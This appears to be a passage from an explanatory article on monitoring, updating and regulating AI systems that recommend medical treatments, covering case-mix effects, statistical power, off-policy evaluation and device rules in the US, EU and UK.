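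New drugs can make a treatment policy outdated even when the software works correctly. A lung cancer policy that chooses from a fixed list can't recommend a drug that arrives later. Adding the drug to the list isn't enough, because a better second treatment can change which first treatment is best. The hospital needs evidence about the new sequences and may have to suspend advice for affected patients until it has some. Guideline-based systems also need updates, and the GOLDEN BRIDGE II investigators told NeuroNews that theirs might need them constantly.

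Changes in case mix can hide harm or create a false alarm. Suppose 40% of severely ill patients and 15% of others die. If severe cases make up 20% of admissions, overall mortality is 20%. If their share rises to 36%, perhaps because a nearby hospital has closed, mortality rises to 24% even though the advice is as good as before. Monitoring the two groups separately would show that mortality had not changed in either.

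One hospital may also have too few patients to notice a real problem. A hospital with 200 patients a year and 20% mortality would expect 40 deaths, but chance could easily produce between 29 and 51. An update that raised mortality to 24% would cause about eight more deaths, too few to stand out from this variation. Hospitals can detect such changes sooner by pooling their results and by watching for earlier signs, such as a sudden rise in recommended doses. Zhao suggests tracking the treatments a system recommends, clinicians' overrides, data quality, and outcomes in different groups of patients. A large change in any of these should lead to a review, a return to an earlier version or a new prospective test.

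Comparing outcomes by whether doctors followed the advice is a poor way to monitor benefit. In a study of TREWS, another sepsis warning system, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* treats this as rare prospective evidence of benefit. But the study did not randomise clinicians' responses, and patients whose clinicians did not act within three hours may have differed in other ways that affected their survival.

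The system's advice also changes the records that researchers would use to check or retrain it. Suppose doctors gave drug A to 40% of suitable patients before launch, and the system's recommendations of drug B reduce this to 4%. In an off-policy evaluation of a policy that always gives A, each patient who received A would now count as 25 patients instead of 2.5. If drug A later became the better choice, for example because bacteria had grown resistant to drug B, the records might contain too few patients who received A to show it. A system retrained on these records would mostly learn to repeat its earlier advice.

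Hospitals can limit this damage by recording the advice, the model version, the doctor's initial plan and the treatment the patient received. When two treatments seem equally good, hospitals could also ask patients to consent to being randomly assigned one of them. This would preserve overlap and show whether the treatments were still equally good.

### Rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

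In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, not analyse medical images or signals, and let the professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that quotes the relevant guideline may qualify, but the AI Clinician probably would not, because a doctor treating a patient in shock has little time to examine why a policy learned from thousands of admissions recommends a particular dose.

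Software outside the exemption generally needs authorisation from the FDA unless it belongs to a low-risk category. Since the end of 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, so that a manufacturer can make them without a new application each time. Joshi and colleagues want such plans to consider how an update affects patients' outcomes as well as the software's accuracy.

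The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It places software that informs treatment decisions in a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in the highest class if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A system that chooses cancer drugs could fall into the highest class, for which an independent body must assess the evidence before sale. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight, but these do not yet apply to medical devices.

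Great Britain still relies on its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate modern AI and put much medical software in the lowest risk class. The regulator, the MHRA, plans to move some of this software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. None of these three sets of rules automatically requires a randomised trial showing that patients do better, so a hospital can legally buy a treatment-recommending system that has never been tested in one.
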